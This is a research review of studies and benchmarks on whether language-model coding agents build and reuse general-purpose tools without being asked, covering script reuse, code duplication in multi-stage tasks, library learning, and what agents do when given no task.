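# Do language-model agents build general-purpose tools without being asked?

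## What does it mean to build a general-purpose tool unprompted?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do programming work. It reads files, runs commands, edits code and checks the results, often with no person involved between steps. It also writes plenty of code that the user never asked for and may never see, such as searches, quick tests and scripts that print a single value. Some of that code would be useful again. A human programmer who keeps running into the same chore will eventually write a proper tool for it, and perhaps share it with colleagues. Some practitioners report that coding agents seldom do this unless told to. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a tool and what counts as being told to build one, and both are matters of degree.

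### Agents, scaffolds and sessions

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to pursue a given goal. Tools here are the actions available to the model, such as reading a file or running a shell command, not programs the agent has written itself. In the loop, a program sends the model the task description, and the model returns text that may include a request for an action. The program carries out the request, sometimes after asking the user for permission, then adds the output to the record of the exchange and sends the whole record back to the model. This repeats until the model's reply marks the task as complete.

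The scaffold is the program around the model. It includes the instructions, the memory, the interfaces to tools and the control logic, and many writers now call it a harness (Ren, Chen and colleagues, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). The developer, not the user, supplies its standing instructions, called the system prompt, which set out "the overall scenario for the agent" (*Agents of Discovery*, 2025). Some scaffolds connect the model to browsers, databases and ticket systems, while others provide little more than a shell (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, 2026). A shell is enough for building tools, because it lets an agent write a program to disk and run it again later. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes the company's skills and memory features as combinations of a shell and a text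 editor.

A session is one continuous run of the loop, with one growing record. The next session does not normally begin with that record. *Your Coding Agent Is a Junior Engineer Who Never Reads the Tests* (tianpan.co, 2026) says that an agent "starts every session at zero". The agent has the prompt, the files that the scaffold loads and whatever it can find in the repository, which is the project's folder of code and its history.

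Files sometimes outlast the record. A script that an agent saves in a project folder on a developer's laptop stays there, but one saved in a disposable container, a sealed-off working environment, is lost when the scaffold deletes the container after the task. A surviving file is still of little use if no agent finds it in a later session. An agent can mention the file in a guidance file, typically named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the scaffold loads at the start of each session. Robbes and colleagues found that agents sometimes write these guidance files themselves and that developers usually commit them to the repository. So an agent that writes a parser can make it usable in later sessions by adding a line about it to the guidance file, while an unexplained script in a temporary folder will probably go unused.

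Agents sometimes leave things for later sessions. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that agents in the AI Village, a project that gives frontier models computers and open-ended goals, use their Google and GitHub accounts to store handoff notes and lessons for future versions of themselves. But an agent that habitually writes notes won't necessarily also write programs for later use.

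### From a one-off script to shared infrastructure

Suppose a user gives an agent the log file of a nightly data import and asks why the import failed. The agent could answer with very little code or a lot, and four kinds of artefact are worth distinguishing.

| Artefact | What the agent does in the log case | Evidence that would place it there |
|---|---|---|
| One-off script | Types a search command, or pipes ten lines of Python into the interpreter | The code runs for one step and nothing calls it again |
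| Task tool | Saves a parser for this file and queries it several times | A saved file, with runs that answer different questions in the same task |
| General-purpose tool | Writes a parser that accepts any log in the project | The file path is an argument, the code handles formats absent from this log, a usage note exists; a later task runs it |
| Shared infrastructure | Installs the parser for the whole team | Other people or agents run it, or their programs depend on it |

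The boundary between a one-off script and a task tool is the easiest to observe. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts scripts into file-based ones and ephemeral ones, which the agent passes straight to the interpreter without saving them to disk. But a saved file isn't necessarily a task tool, because the agent may never run it again. *CUAWright* (2026), which describes an interface for agents that operate a computer, tests for reuse by counting files that appear in at least two separate execution commands. Its GPT-5.6 Sol agent created 776 executable files over a set of desktop tasks, and 192 of them, about a quarter, met this test. The test can overcount reuse, because a script that crashes, gets a small repair and runs again would also pass.

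To show that a tool is general-purpose, an observer has to look beyond the task it was built for. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of agents that do office work, separately counts the tools an agent creates, those it invokes, and those it invokes in later tasks. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 created 21 tools, invoked 19, and invoked 12 in later tasks; for GPT-5.5 the counts were 12, 10 and 6. These agents worked in a set-up that provided for making tools, which the study compared with plain shell access, so the counts do not measure how often agents build tools unprompted. They do show how much the answer depends on the definition, since Opus created nearly twice as many tools as it invoked in later tasks.

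Later use is strong evidence that a tool is general, but a narrow log parser may happen to fit tomorrow's log, and a general one may go unused because no similar failure occurs. A more direct check is to run the tool on inputs its writer did not have, such as the project's other logs. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) does something close to this in training. The model writes a tool on simpler tasks, and its reward depends on how the tool performs on harder queries, which favours reusable abstractions over shortcuts.

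Some systems designed around tool-making fail such a check. *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) describes the tools of Live-SWE-agent, a scaffold in which the agent writes its own tools while it works, as "typically ephemeral".

Shared infrastructure requires other users, and usually has to be installed. Anthropic's documentation describes two ways to make lasting additions to Claude Code, its coding agent. One is to connect a server that offers new tools through a standard protocol, and the other is to write a skill, a reusable workflow in the form of a prompt. Either step changes what later sessions contain, perhaps including other people's. An unrequested tool is most likely to annoy someone at this step, because a user who wanted to know why an import failed may not want a new command on every colleague's machine.

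### From an order to no cue at all

Whether a parser counts as unprompted depends on the cues the agent received before building it. A cue is anything in the task, system prompt, examples, reminders or available actions that suggests building a tool. For the log task, cues might range from strong to absent as follows.

- An explicit order: the user asks for the cause of the failure and for a reusable log parser.
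- A general invitation: the system prompt says that the agent may create any tools that would help it.
- A worked example: the prompt includes a record of an earlier task in which an agent wrote and saved a parser.
- A periodic reminder: every ten steps the scaffold inserts a question about whether a tool would speed up the work.
- A "save tool" action: the list of actions includes one for storing a program, and no text recommends it.
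- No cue: the agent has a shell, the log and the question.

This order follows how openly each cue mentions tools. It may not match the size of the effect, since a vivid example might well influence a model more than a polite invitation. Real prompts also mix the categories. In *Can coding agents self-improve?*, an account of trials with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Alessio began with an order ("you should create a new local tool") and later asked each model which tools it would build for itself to be more productive. The later prompt leaves the choice of tools open, but its wording implies that the model would build some.

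Weak cues are worth checking for because they are easy to overlook. One such cue is an available action. *Seeing like an agent* recounts that when Anthropic wanted Claude to get better at asking its users questions, it built a dedicated question-asking action. If an action can draw out questions, a "save tool" action can presumably draw out saved tools. Another weak cue is generic advice about working habits. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave agents a store that the instructions described as a convenience for their own use, without mentioning that another agent could write to it. Nearly every GPT-6 Astra agent listed the store's contents again after the partner had written there when the instructions included a clause about rechecking the store, and none did without it. The clause did not mention a partner, but it determined whether agents did something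 an observer might have called spontaneous.

Cues can also discourage an agent from building tools. Hu and colleagues quote Claude Code's built-in instruction to "NEVER create files unless they're absolutely necessary for achieving your goal." Claude Code's repeated scripts were mainly ephemeral, while Mini-SWE-Agent, a bare scaffold without that instruction, also produced repeated scripts as files. The two scaffolds differ in other ways, notably their editing actions, so the comparison cannot isolate the instruction's effect. Still, if an agent under such a rule saves no parser, we cannot tell whether it would save one without the rule. For the same reason, describing a tool as built "unprompted" is incomplete without specifying which cues were absent. Even if the user types only the question, an existing folder of helper scripts in the repository is a cue, as is a guidance file with instructions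 to write them.

### Capability and propensity

Capability is what an agent can do when told, while propensity is how often it does something when free to choose. An agent that writes an excellent log parser on request has shown that it can write one, but not how often it would do so unprompted. An agent that never writes one unprompted does not thereby show that it is unable to, because it may have had no occasion to or may default to something quicker.

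Coding benchmarks mostly measure capability. The widely used SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real defect from an open-source project and uses tests to check the repair. The score does not depend on how the agent made the repair. Hu and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Code repaired a defect in Django, a web framework, and passed. It generated four similar inline test scripts that shared 21 lines of logic, at about 7% of the task's cost. A run that saved those lines once and reused them would have received the same score. A benchmark of separate tasks also does not reward an agent for building a tool that would help only in a later task. Tekofsky makes a more general point in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, which is that standard benchmarks show whether a model can solve a problem, but not what happens when it has a computer and an open-ended goal.

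*Tool-Genesis* (2026) tests whether models can infer from abstract requirements which tools are needed, and then write them. Strong models often failed to produce precise interfaces or correct code at the first attempt, so a low rate of unprompted tool-building could come partly from a lack of skill. But the benchmark does not measure whether models build tools unprompted, because every model was told to build them.

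*AllocBench* (2026) comes closer to testing the choice to build a tool. It gives an agent a stream of tasks and limits how many scripts it may write, so the agent has to judge which tasks will recur often enough to justify writing a tool. Even the most capable models tested did not become more selective as the limit tightened, as a sensible agent would, although they could allocate a budget well in an abstract version of the problem. The limit also reminds the agent that it can write scripts, so the test measures judgement when a cue is present.

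A small pilot by Klein-Seetharaman (2026), in *Resource-Bounded Discovery of Reusable Actions*, separates recognising that a tool is possible from constructing it and using it. The agent must open eight locked doors within 36 actions. It can examine doors for keys, which turn up at random and can repeat, and this takes about 30 actions on average. Or it can combine two of the parts it finds into a machine that yields the right key for any door, which brings the best total to about 17 actions. Five models played eight episodes each. Gemini 2.5 Pro built the machine in 88% of its episodes and Claude Opus 4.8 in 38%, yet Opus solved more episodes (50% against 38%). Every model that built the machine then used it. Eight episodes per model, in a puzzle that lists "combine" as an available action, are weak evidence about software work. Still, a model that builds tools more often evidently need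 not succeed more often, which is one more reason not to infer a model's propensity to build tools from its score.

Alessio's trial had a different result. Both models built a set of developer tools on request. He then gave them the real job of rewriting a podcast application and told them that they could use the tools but didn't have to. Afterwards, both reported that they had used none of the tools they had built, except those already familiar to them. He repeated the job after a round of improvements, and GPT-5 again reported no use. This was one informal project, the main evidence was the models' own reports, and the models are more than a year old. Still, it illustrates that models told to build tools may not go on to use them.

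Propensity is harder to measure than capability because there is no request to grade the result against, a problem that Google Labs' *situationally aware agents* raises about proactive agents. An evaluator also has to decide when building would have been appropriate. The software engineer ezyang (2026), in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, imagines an agent that is asked for a command-line calculator and adds a test suite, crash reporting and telemetry. These additions would be absurd for a toy, but leaving out the tests would be negligent for a product about to reach users. A senior engineer adds what the situation needs, whereas an assistant's first duty is to follow the instruction. Ezyang adds that a model and scaffold may be capable of the senior engineer's behaviour without anyone asking for it. The rate at which a deployed agent builds tools can't show by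 itself whether those tools are initiative or clutter.

### The claim

The claim is that unprompted agents freely write one-off scripts and sometimes write task tools, but seldom build general-purpose tools or shared infrastructure. Practitioners have made similar observations from their own use. Alessio concluded in 2025 that getting models to use new tools takes stronger enforcement than a prompt. jedi.be's *building my own tools instead of reusing* says that Claude Code "doesn't encourage reuse" and builds from scratch by default, so the developer has to point it at existing projects by hand. That complaint is about existing tools, while Alessio's is about tools built on request. Neither counted how often an agent built a general tool unprompted, and no study seems to have measured that rate directly.

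Recent models also give some reason to doubt the claim. *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026) describes two days with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Willison gave the model a screenshot of a stray scrollbar and a one-line prompt. According to his list of its steps, the model worked out how to run the development server, tried the page in several browsers and built a separate test page to reproduce the fault. Nobody had asked for the test page, so such an agent does not wait for instructions at every step. But the page served to investigate one scrollbar. It is about as narrow as the parser for a single log file, and the claim is about more general tools.

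## What do agents write and reuse when nobody asks for tools?

Willison's test page is one user's observation of one model. *CUAWright* comes closest to a count. Its scaffold lets a computer-using agent act only through terminal commands. The agent opens applications, edits documents and controls a web browser by typing commands or writing programs, and it takes a screenshot only when it needs one. Files stay on disk throughout the task, so the agent can still use a script from the tenth step at the hundredth.

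### Scripts that agents save during a task

The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 105 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop jobs such as filing an expense claim or editing a set of slides. The model saved at least one executable file in 89 of the tasks (84.8%). It wrote 776 files in total, about seven per task, and the median run lasted 101 turns. Most of the files extracted information, operated application windows, built or edited documents, or checked results. Only 24.7% of them were reused, which the paper defines as appearing in at least two commands.

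In two of the published traces, the agent wrote short scripts and reused them. One task was to file a reimbursement claim for a conference trip, using receipts in a mail inbox and charges in a bank account. The agent wrote an 18-line script that opens an email by its subject line and prints its contents, and a 12-line script that searches the bank's transactions. It then called the two scripts 13 times, once for each email or charge it needed. In the other task, a laboratory head wanted an abnormal cloud-computing bill investigated and fixed. The agent wrote a 37-line script that finds a control on a web page by its name and clicks it. It ran this script 15 more times to delete storage volumes, deactivate an access key and post an update for the team.

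All three scripts are task tools, since the agent saved each one once and ran it with different arguments for different steps of the same job. The click script is a little more general, because nothing in its description ties it to billing and it would probably work on many other web pages. So an agent can write fairly general code while solving a narrow problem. But these traces are the paper's chosen illustrations, and the typical reused file may well be less impressive.

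The 24.7% figure is a rough measure of task tools. It could be considerably too high because it includes reruns after a repair, which the paper does not separate from calls with new arguments. The test can also miss reuse. For example, the click script builds on a 115-line helper for communicating with the browser, but a helper that other programs load may not appear in any command. A command that applies a script to fifty documents also counts as only one use. The figure covers only reuse within a task, so it can't show whether an agent would find or run the same script in a later job.

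It is also unclear whether the agent wrote these files unprompted. The paper calls the tool-making emergent but does not include the standard prompt, so readers cannot check whether that prompt invited the agent to make tools. The appendix gives only the prompt for a variant of the experiment in which the agent is not allowed to write files.

Whatever the prompt said, parts of the setup encouraged the agent to write scripts. The scaffold supplies small Python programs for taking and viewing screenshots, so the agent routinely runs scripts with arguments. An agent with only a terminal also has to write some code to do almost anything on a web page. The designers clearly hoped for reusable scripts, since Microsoft's *Webwright*, an earlier browser scaffold with the same lead author, promotes scripts that an agent can rerun, adapt and share across tasks. They may not have told the model to write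 such scripts, but their aim makes it more important to see the missing prompt. The safest reading is that GPT-5.6 Sol routinely saves scripts when it can act only through a terminal, under instructions that remain unpublished.

The variant without file-writing gives some idea of how useful the files were. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol not to write to the file system from the terminal, its mean partial score fell from 67.9 to 55.5, and the share of tasks it completed in full fell from 27.6% to 15.5%. But the ban also stopped the agent from saving notes or intermediate results and from editing documents with a program. It had to make each change through the application's windows, using simulated mouse and keyboard input. The loss of reusable scripts therefore explains only part of both drops, and how much is unknown.

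### Reuse of code from earlier tasks

To find out whether agents return to their own code in later tasks, researchers have to keep the files and start a new session. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with RepoReuse, a benchmark of 75 chains of five programming tasks, set in five mature Python libraries. In each task, the agent adds a new module to the library, typically with three functions. Each session starts with no record of the previous ones, but the project folder still contains everything the agent wrote earlier, including any mistakes.

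GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3 were each tested in two scaffolds: mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a shell, and OpenCode, which has dedicated actions for reading, searching and editing. The eight combinations of model and scaffold came to 3,000 tasks in total.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a reference solution for each task when the researchers built the benchmark. Each solution calls some functions from the original library and, from the second task onwards, some from earlier tasks. The benchmark counts these as the functions the agent should reuse. To see how the scoring works, suppose the second task in a chain is to summarise a log by day, and the reference solution calls two functions from the first task, one that parses a line and one that groups entries by date. The agent opens both functions, calls the parser, and writes its own grouping code.

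- Recall is the share of these functions whose source the agent read during the current task. Here it is two out of two, or 100%.
- The reuse rate is the share that the agent's new code calls. Here it is one out of two, or 50%.
- The duplicated-chain rate is the share of chains in which the agent has rewritten at least one such function. Suppose the old grouping function calls five other functions, and the new code calls four of those five directly. That meets the benchmark's threshold of 80%, so the chain counts as duplicated from this task on. The benchmark applies this check only to functions that call at least three others.

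Agents read nearly all of their own relevant code, with recall of at least 98.9% in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. But average self-reuse, the rate at which they reused their own earlier functions, fell from 83.9% in the second task of a chain to 69.1% in the fifth. It fell in every combination, by between 8 and 24 points. Self-reuse varied much more by model than by scaffold. Changing the scaffold moved a model's average by about four points at most, whereas the best and worst models in OpenCode were 19 points apart.

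By contrast, agents' reuse of the library's original functions fell by only about three points on average, even though they read 83.6% of the relevant ones in the first task and only 35.4% in the fifth. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents took the calls from their own earlier code without looking at the functions. If so, an agent doesn't need to read a function to reuse it, and may not reuse one it has read.

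Meanwhile, the duplicated-chain rate rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% after the fifth, while pass rates barely moved. The measure is cumulative, so a chain stays counted once it contains a duplicate. If every task carried the same 13.8% risk of a first duplicate, about 52% of chains would contain one after five tasks, close to the reported figure. The average result is therefore consistent with agents adding copies at a steady rate, and does not show that they duplicate more often as the tasks go on.

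In one chain of tasks in the plotting library seaborn, an agent passed its tests but duplicated its own work. In the fourth task, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote a function that centres a column of numbers within groups by subtracting each group's mean. The fifth task asked for summaries of centred values, and its description listed the earlier function. The agent read that function in full, then rewrote the conversion, grouping and centring in a module of 262 lines. The reference solution called the old function and needed 68 lines. The agent's version passed all ten tests. The old function returned plain tuples, which are somewhat awkward for further calculation, so the agent may have had a reason to start afresh. Still, anyone who changes the centring rule must now change it in both places.

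These figures measure prompted reuse. Every task included a general instruction to look for existing modules and "reuse them where it makes sense", and the default description also listed the agent's earlier functions and encouraged their use. Without those cues the rates might be lower. But the benchmark may also make agents look worse than they are, because it scores them against one reference solution, although a good alternative might call other functions, and forbids them to modify existing files. When an old function almost fits a new case, a programmer would usually add an option to it, which is often how a narrow function becomes a general one. In RepoReuse an agent can only call the old function unchanged, work around it or write another.

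#### What the agent knows about its earlier work

Ma and colleagues then ran Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode under three conditions, varying the task description's note about earlier work. The agent's old code stayed in the project folder in all three.

| Note in the task description | Self-reuse | Chains with a duplicate after five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 89.3% |
| List of earlier functions, with their location, inputs, outputs and behaviour | 67.8% | 69.3% |
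| Complete source code of earlier submissions | 29.2% | 94.7% |

Agents may have made better use of the list of functions than of the full source code because the list was shorter, because it came with a sentence encouraging the agent to reuse the functions, or both. The source code came without that sentence, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two factors. Adding the sentence to the source code would have helped to separate them.

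Even with this confound, the experiment shows that seeing the full source was not enough to make Qwen3.7-plus reuse most of its relevant earlier functions. It called fewer than a third of them. The rate was about the same in the condition with no note, which is the closest of the three to an agent opening an old project without help. The experiment tested only one model, and in the main experiment DeepSeek-v4.1-flash reused far more of its own code than Qwen3.7-plus did, so the 30% rate should not be generalized to all coding agents.

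The list also had a drawback. The agent opened an average of 27.7 files per task with no note but 13.5 with the list, and its reuse of the library's original functions fell from 58.9% to 50.5%. An agent with an index of its own work apparently relies on it and explores less of everything else.

### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) let agents reorganise or rewrite any of their old code. In each of its 36 problems, the agent writes a program and then a series of extensions, for 196 stages in all. The specification covers only the program's external behaviour, so the agent decides how to structure the code. The agent starts each stage in a fresh session with its own files from the previous stage. The study covered 15 models, most of them in their provider's own scaffold, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

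In one problem, for example, the agent has to write a code-search program. The first version handles only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds a common interface for languages can add a new one with little work, while an agent that scatters language-specific rules through the program has to rework it each time. The first specification doesn't mention other languages, so a narrow first version is reasonable. By the fifth stage, the agent has had to extend the list of languages once, and the case for a common interface is much clearer.

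The researchers measured two symptoms of poor structure. Verbosity is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate the structure of other lines. Structural erosion measures how far a program's complexity has collected in a few large functions. For each function *f* they calculate

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

where CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the function, and SLOC is its number of source lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose CC is above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with 20 paths, and five functions of 25 lines with 4 paths each. The large function has a mass of 200 and each small one has a mass of 20, so erosion is 200 out of 300, or 0.67. The average in the agents' programs was 0.68.

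Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity rose during 75.5%. The duplicated part of verbosity grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by 0.3%. Almost all the growth in verbosity was therefore in repeated code, where a shared function would have helped.

On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 started with a 38-line main function that used Python's standard parser for command-line options. By the eighth and last stage, the function had 240 lines and its cyclomatic complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced the standard parser with a hand-written loop that gave each of seven options its own nearly identical pair of branches, and it never wrote a helper for the repeated step. Such a helper would be useful only inside this program, so its absence is weak evidence about whether agents build tools for other projects. But programmers also write tools because they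 need to repeat a step, and the agent had that need seven times in this function.

*Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, a blog post about an earlier version of the benchmark with 20 problems, describes a similar case in more detail. Claude Opus 4.5 was writing a program that evaluates logic circuits, which included a 65-line function for parsing values such as binary numbers. The next stage required support for an unknown value, written X. The agent copied the function into a new 75-line version that accepted X, although one extra option would have been enough. It also wrote a second evaluator class, copying much of the code from the first. It then added more than 4,500 lines over the remaining stages without merging the two parsing functions.

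The same post has a partial counterexample, which shows that agents do sometimes build a reusable component when an extension calls for one. When the code-search problem required a new kind of search rule, Opus 4.5 extended its existing function correctly and put the new matching logic into a separate class. GPT-5.2-Codex, given the same specification, ended up with a function of over 140 lines that built the same kind of result in four places. The larger study is better evidence of how common the problem is, because the post's examples were chosen to support a complaint and both models are now well behind the best available.

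Agents were instructed to write a program that fully meets the specification, and the prompt added, "That is all you need to do." This wording strongly discourages building anything extra, though it doesn't forbid it. Agents also received no credit for clean structure and could not see the quality scores. The benchmark therefore shows what agents do under narrow instructions, which many users give, but not what they would do if the prompt were less restrictive.

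Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts on three OpenAI models. One listed bad habits to avoid, including very large functions, and the other required a plan before any code. For GPT-5.5, the list of bad habits cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the share of stages in which the program passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. In most cases the code started out better but then deteriorated about as fast as it did without these prompts, although GPT-5.4's code improved over the stages with the list. Both prompts also included instructions to avoid trivial wrappers and "a ton of helper methods", which discouraged some of the small abstractions that might have reduced duplication.

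Duplication probably did little harm to the agents' later work over the benchmark's three to eight stages. The share of duplicated lines at one stage had almost no correlation with the next stage's pass rate (−0.04) and only a weak one with its cost (0.11). Program length predicted both better. Duplicated code may well still cause problems for a human maintainer later.

For comparison, the researchers applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects. Average verbosity was 0.19 in the projects and 0.44 in the agents' programs, and average erosion was 0.34 in the projects and 0.68 in the agents' programs. The agents' code also deteriorated faster per step, but this is hard to interpret because a step for an agent is a whole new feature, while a step for a human project is the gap between two sampled commits. The difference in average levels is more informative, but people have had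 years to clean up the maintained projects, while the agents were told to do only what was necessary. We can reasonably conclude that the agents left more repetition than maintained projects usually contain, but we can't tell from this comparison how a human programmer would have done under the same prompt and deadline.

### Earlier systems that stored tools

The agents in these two benchmarks wrote code that the task required. Earlier research explicitly asked language models to build up a library of reusable tools, and its results are a reason for caution in judging success. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two such systems for mathematics. The systems' designers had reported higher accuracy than comparable systems and attributed this at least partly to the growing library.

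LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs and stores lemmas, which are small proven results, for use in later proofs. It learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them appeared in the model's prompt in the published logs of its successful final attempts. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in more than two. A looser search by lemma name, which allows for changes in the text, found six cases of reuse.

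The other system, TroVE, writes Python programs to answer mathematics questions and stores helper functions in a library. For each question it generates 15 programs, five of which may use the library, and takes a majority vote on the answer. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran it on 3,201 questions, it kept 15 functions of its own. Correct solutions reused only two of them, tests for perfect squares and prime numbers, a total of three times.

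The researchers then prevented the systems from reusing anything. On a sample of 12 problems, they gave LEGO-Prover a separate library for each problem, and it solved one fewer than before. When they stopped TroVE from using its library but let it keep its 15 attempts, its accuracy rose in three of the four subject areas they tested. The gains the original developers reported probably came from repeated attempts, voting and error correction. *LLM Library Learning Fails*, a follow-up by Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), examined LEGO-Prover in more depth and called for evaluations that observe a system's behaviour and give the compared systems equal computing budgets.

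These results are now mainly of historical interest as evidence about models, because TroVE ran on a seven-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama and the LEGO-Prover experiment used GPT-4o-mini. After reading through the dataset behind TroVE, the researchers suspected that its questions offered little to reuse because they were too varied and Python's standard libraries already covered the common parts. Newer agents can do much better on suitable tasks, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in *Is Bash All You Need?*. But a large store of tools and a higher score still don't show that an agent used the tools, so an observer has to count the uses.

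### How far up the artefact scale the evidence goes

| Study | Who decided that the code should exist | Highest step that the evidence reaches |
|---|---|---|
| *CUAWright* | The agent, under an unpublished prompt | Task tool |
| Ma and colleagues | The task, which specified each function | Reuse in later tasks, as with a general-purpose tool, but of functions that the agent had to write |
| Orlanski and colleagues | The task specified the program, and the agent chose its internal structure | Shared helpers inside one program, which the scale does not count as separate tools |
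| Berlot-Attwell and colleagues | The system, which told the model to create lemmas or functions | General-purpose tool by design, but almost always single-use in practice |

No agent in the four studies built shared infrastructure, because none had other people or programs to serve. The studies also don't show an agent deciding by itself to write a tool for later tasks and then using it in one. RepoReuse comes close to showing the later use, but its agent had no choice about writing the functions. If CUAWright's prompt did not ask for tools, that study comes close to showing an agent choosing to write one. The click script from the cloud-billing task might have worked on the next website too, but the agent had no later task to try it on.

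## What do agents do when they are given no task?

Every agent described so far had a job to finish, and writing a tool for later would have taken time away from it. An agent with a folder of files, a Python interpreter and no task doesn't face that tradeoff. Such agents have read files, written philosophy or built calculators. What they do depends heavily on how the prompt describes their freedom, so leaving an agent alone is a less ideal test of initiative than it might seem.

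### Four workplaces and a one-line prompt

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, built four folders that each imitate the working files of a public service: a city running a participatory budget, a hospital planning ward staffing, a college assembling a course catalogue and a municipality monitoring its waterways. Each folder contains records, procedures, notes on the people involved and a schedule. Only the agent changes the contents, so the researchers can attribute whatever happens in the folder to the agent.

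The agent can list, read and write files, create directories, run Python with restricted imports, and end the run. It cannot send anyone a message. It has up to 50 turns and a system prompt of one sentence. Three of the prompts leave everything open:

- "Do what you want."
- "Explore the environment and decide what to do."
- "You have no assigned task."

For comparison, a fourth prompt gives a small task: "Create a short text file summarizing the files in the directory." Each of the ten models ran 15 times with each prompt in each folder, for a total of 2,400 runs, 1,800 of them with the open-ended prompts.

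Agents read the records in 96.9% of the open-ended runs but produced an artefact or chose their own task in only 18.7%. When given the explicit task, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only half. Across all runs, agents spent 84.1% of their turns exploring the folder, and in about a third of those turns they reread files.

The 18.7% figure is a generous count. A run qualifies if one turn creates a file, even an empty one, or if the agent merely sets itself a task. Kozachek and Srivastava therefore also sorted the open-ended runs by the files that existed at the end:

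| Outcome | Share of open-ended runs |
|---|---|
| Wrote nothing and ran out of turns or time | 80.3% |
| Wrote nothing, read at least five records and ended the run | 2.7% |
| Wrote only boilerplate, such as a "hello world" file | 6.3% |
| Wrote something checkable, with no errors | 9.3% |
| Wrote at least one claim that contradicts the records | 1.4% |

These classes don't distinguish programs from reports. A reusable script could count as boilerplate, because that class includes any file that names no record, unit or number, and a general tool tends to take such details as arguments. But the table shows that agents wrote a file of any kind in about 17% of the open-ended runs, so they saved a general-purpose tool in at most that share, and probably in far fewer.

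#### Work that was there to be done

Each folder contains problems for the agents to work on, which the researchers call decision levers. A decision lever is an open problem that the team has the authority to resolve and whose correct resolution can be checked against the records. Decision levers include pending reviews, gaps in the data, and inequities that an agent can find only by comparing several files. In the hospital folder, for example, a lever might be a ward whose planned staffing is below the minimum in the procedures.

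Agents often noticed these problems. The nine models other than Claude Sonnet 4 named at least one lever in 72% of their open-ended runs, but worked on one in only 4.3%. Failure to notice the work therefore explains only a small part of the inactivity.

In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent stated in its reasoning that it needed an instruction or a clarification. Some of these agents might have asked a question, but they had nobody to ask, so the study counts them as inactive. In an earlier sandbox with the same ten models but no workplace records, agents stated such a need in only 1.2% of runs. Realistic records apparently made agents more inclined to wait, and this deference may also limit tool-building. The records did not make agents much more productive on average. The rate was 18.7% with the records and 16.0% in the empty sandbox, and the difference is not statistically significant.

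#### Differences between models

The average hides large differences between models. Six of the ten produced something in fewer than 5% of their open-ended runs. Apertus-8B, a small open model, produced something in 90.0% of its runs and accounts for nearly half of all the productive runs. The average for the other nine is about 11%. Just over half of Apertus's runs ended with nothing but boilerplate, so its activity is a poor sign of useful initiative. In one run, Llama-3.1-8B spent 36 of its 50 turns listing directories, and in between it created four empty directories and wrote the same placeholder file three times.

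Claude Sonnet 4 produced something in 32.2% of its runs. It typically read each file once, wrote a single summary rather than a tool, and stopped.

The rates also depend on the prompt's wording. When the researchers rephrased two of the open-ended prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, its production rate ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the phrasing and the folder. Everything it wrote was boilerplate.

### "See what needs doing"

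Few users tell an agent to do what it wants, but many give a vague instruction and expect the agent to work out the rest. Kozachek and Srivastava therefore added 600 runs with the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." They kept nine models from the main experiment and replaced Claude Sonnet 4, which their provider no longer offered, with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Share of runs in which the agent | Nine models, open-ended prompts | Nine models, "see what needs doing" | Claude Sonnet 4.5, "see what needs doing" |
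|---|---|---|---|
| Read the records | 97% | 90% | 100% |
| Produced an artefact or chose a task | 17% | 19% | 40% |
| Stated that it needed an instruction | 34% | 32% | 97% |
| Named a lever | 72% | 59% | 98% |
| Worked on a lever | 4.3% | 3.1% | 87% |

The new prompt made almost no difference to the nine models. Unlike the other models, Sonnet 4.5 wrote in nearly every run that it needed an instruction, but it usually went ahead without one. Its 40% production rate understates how often it did so, because the measure uses only the main label of each turn and can miss files written along the way. The final folder contained something Sonnet 4.5 had written in 90% of its runs.

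In 35% of its runs, it also wrote at least one file that contradicted the records, for instance by giving a wrong budget figure. None of the other nine models did this under the same prompt, but most of them wrote almost nothing that could have been wrong. A manager who wants an agent to take initiative will have to check more work.

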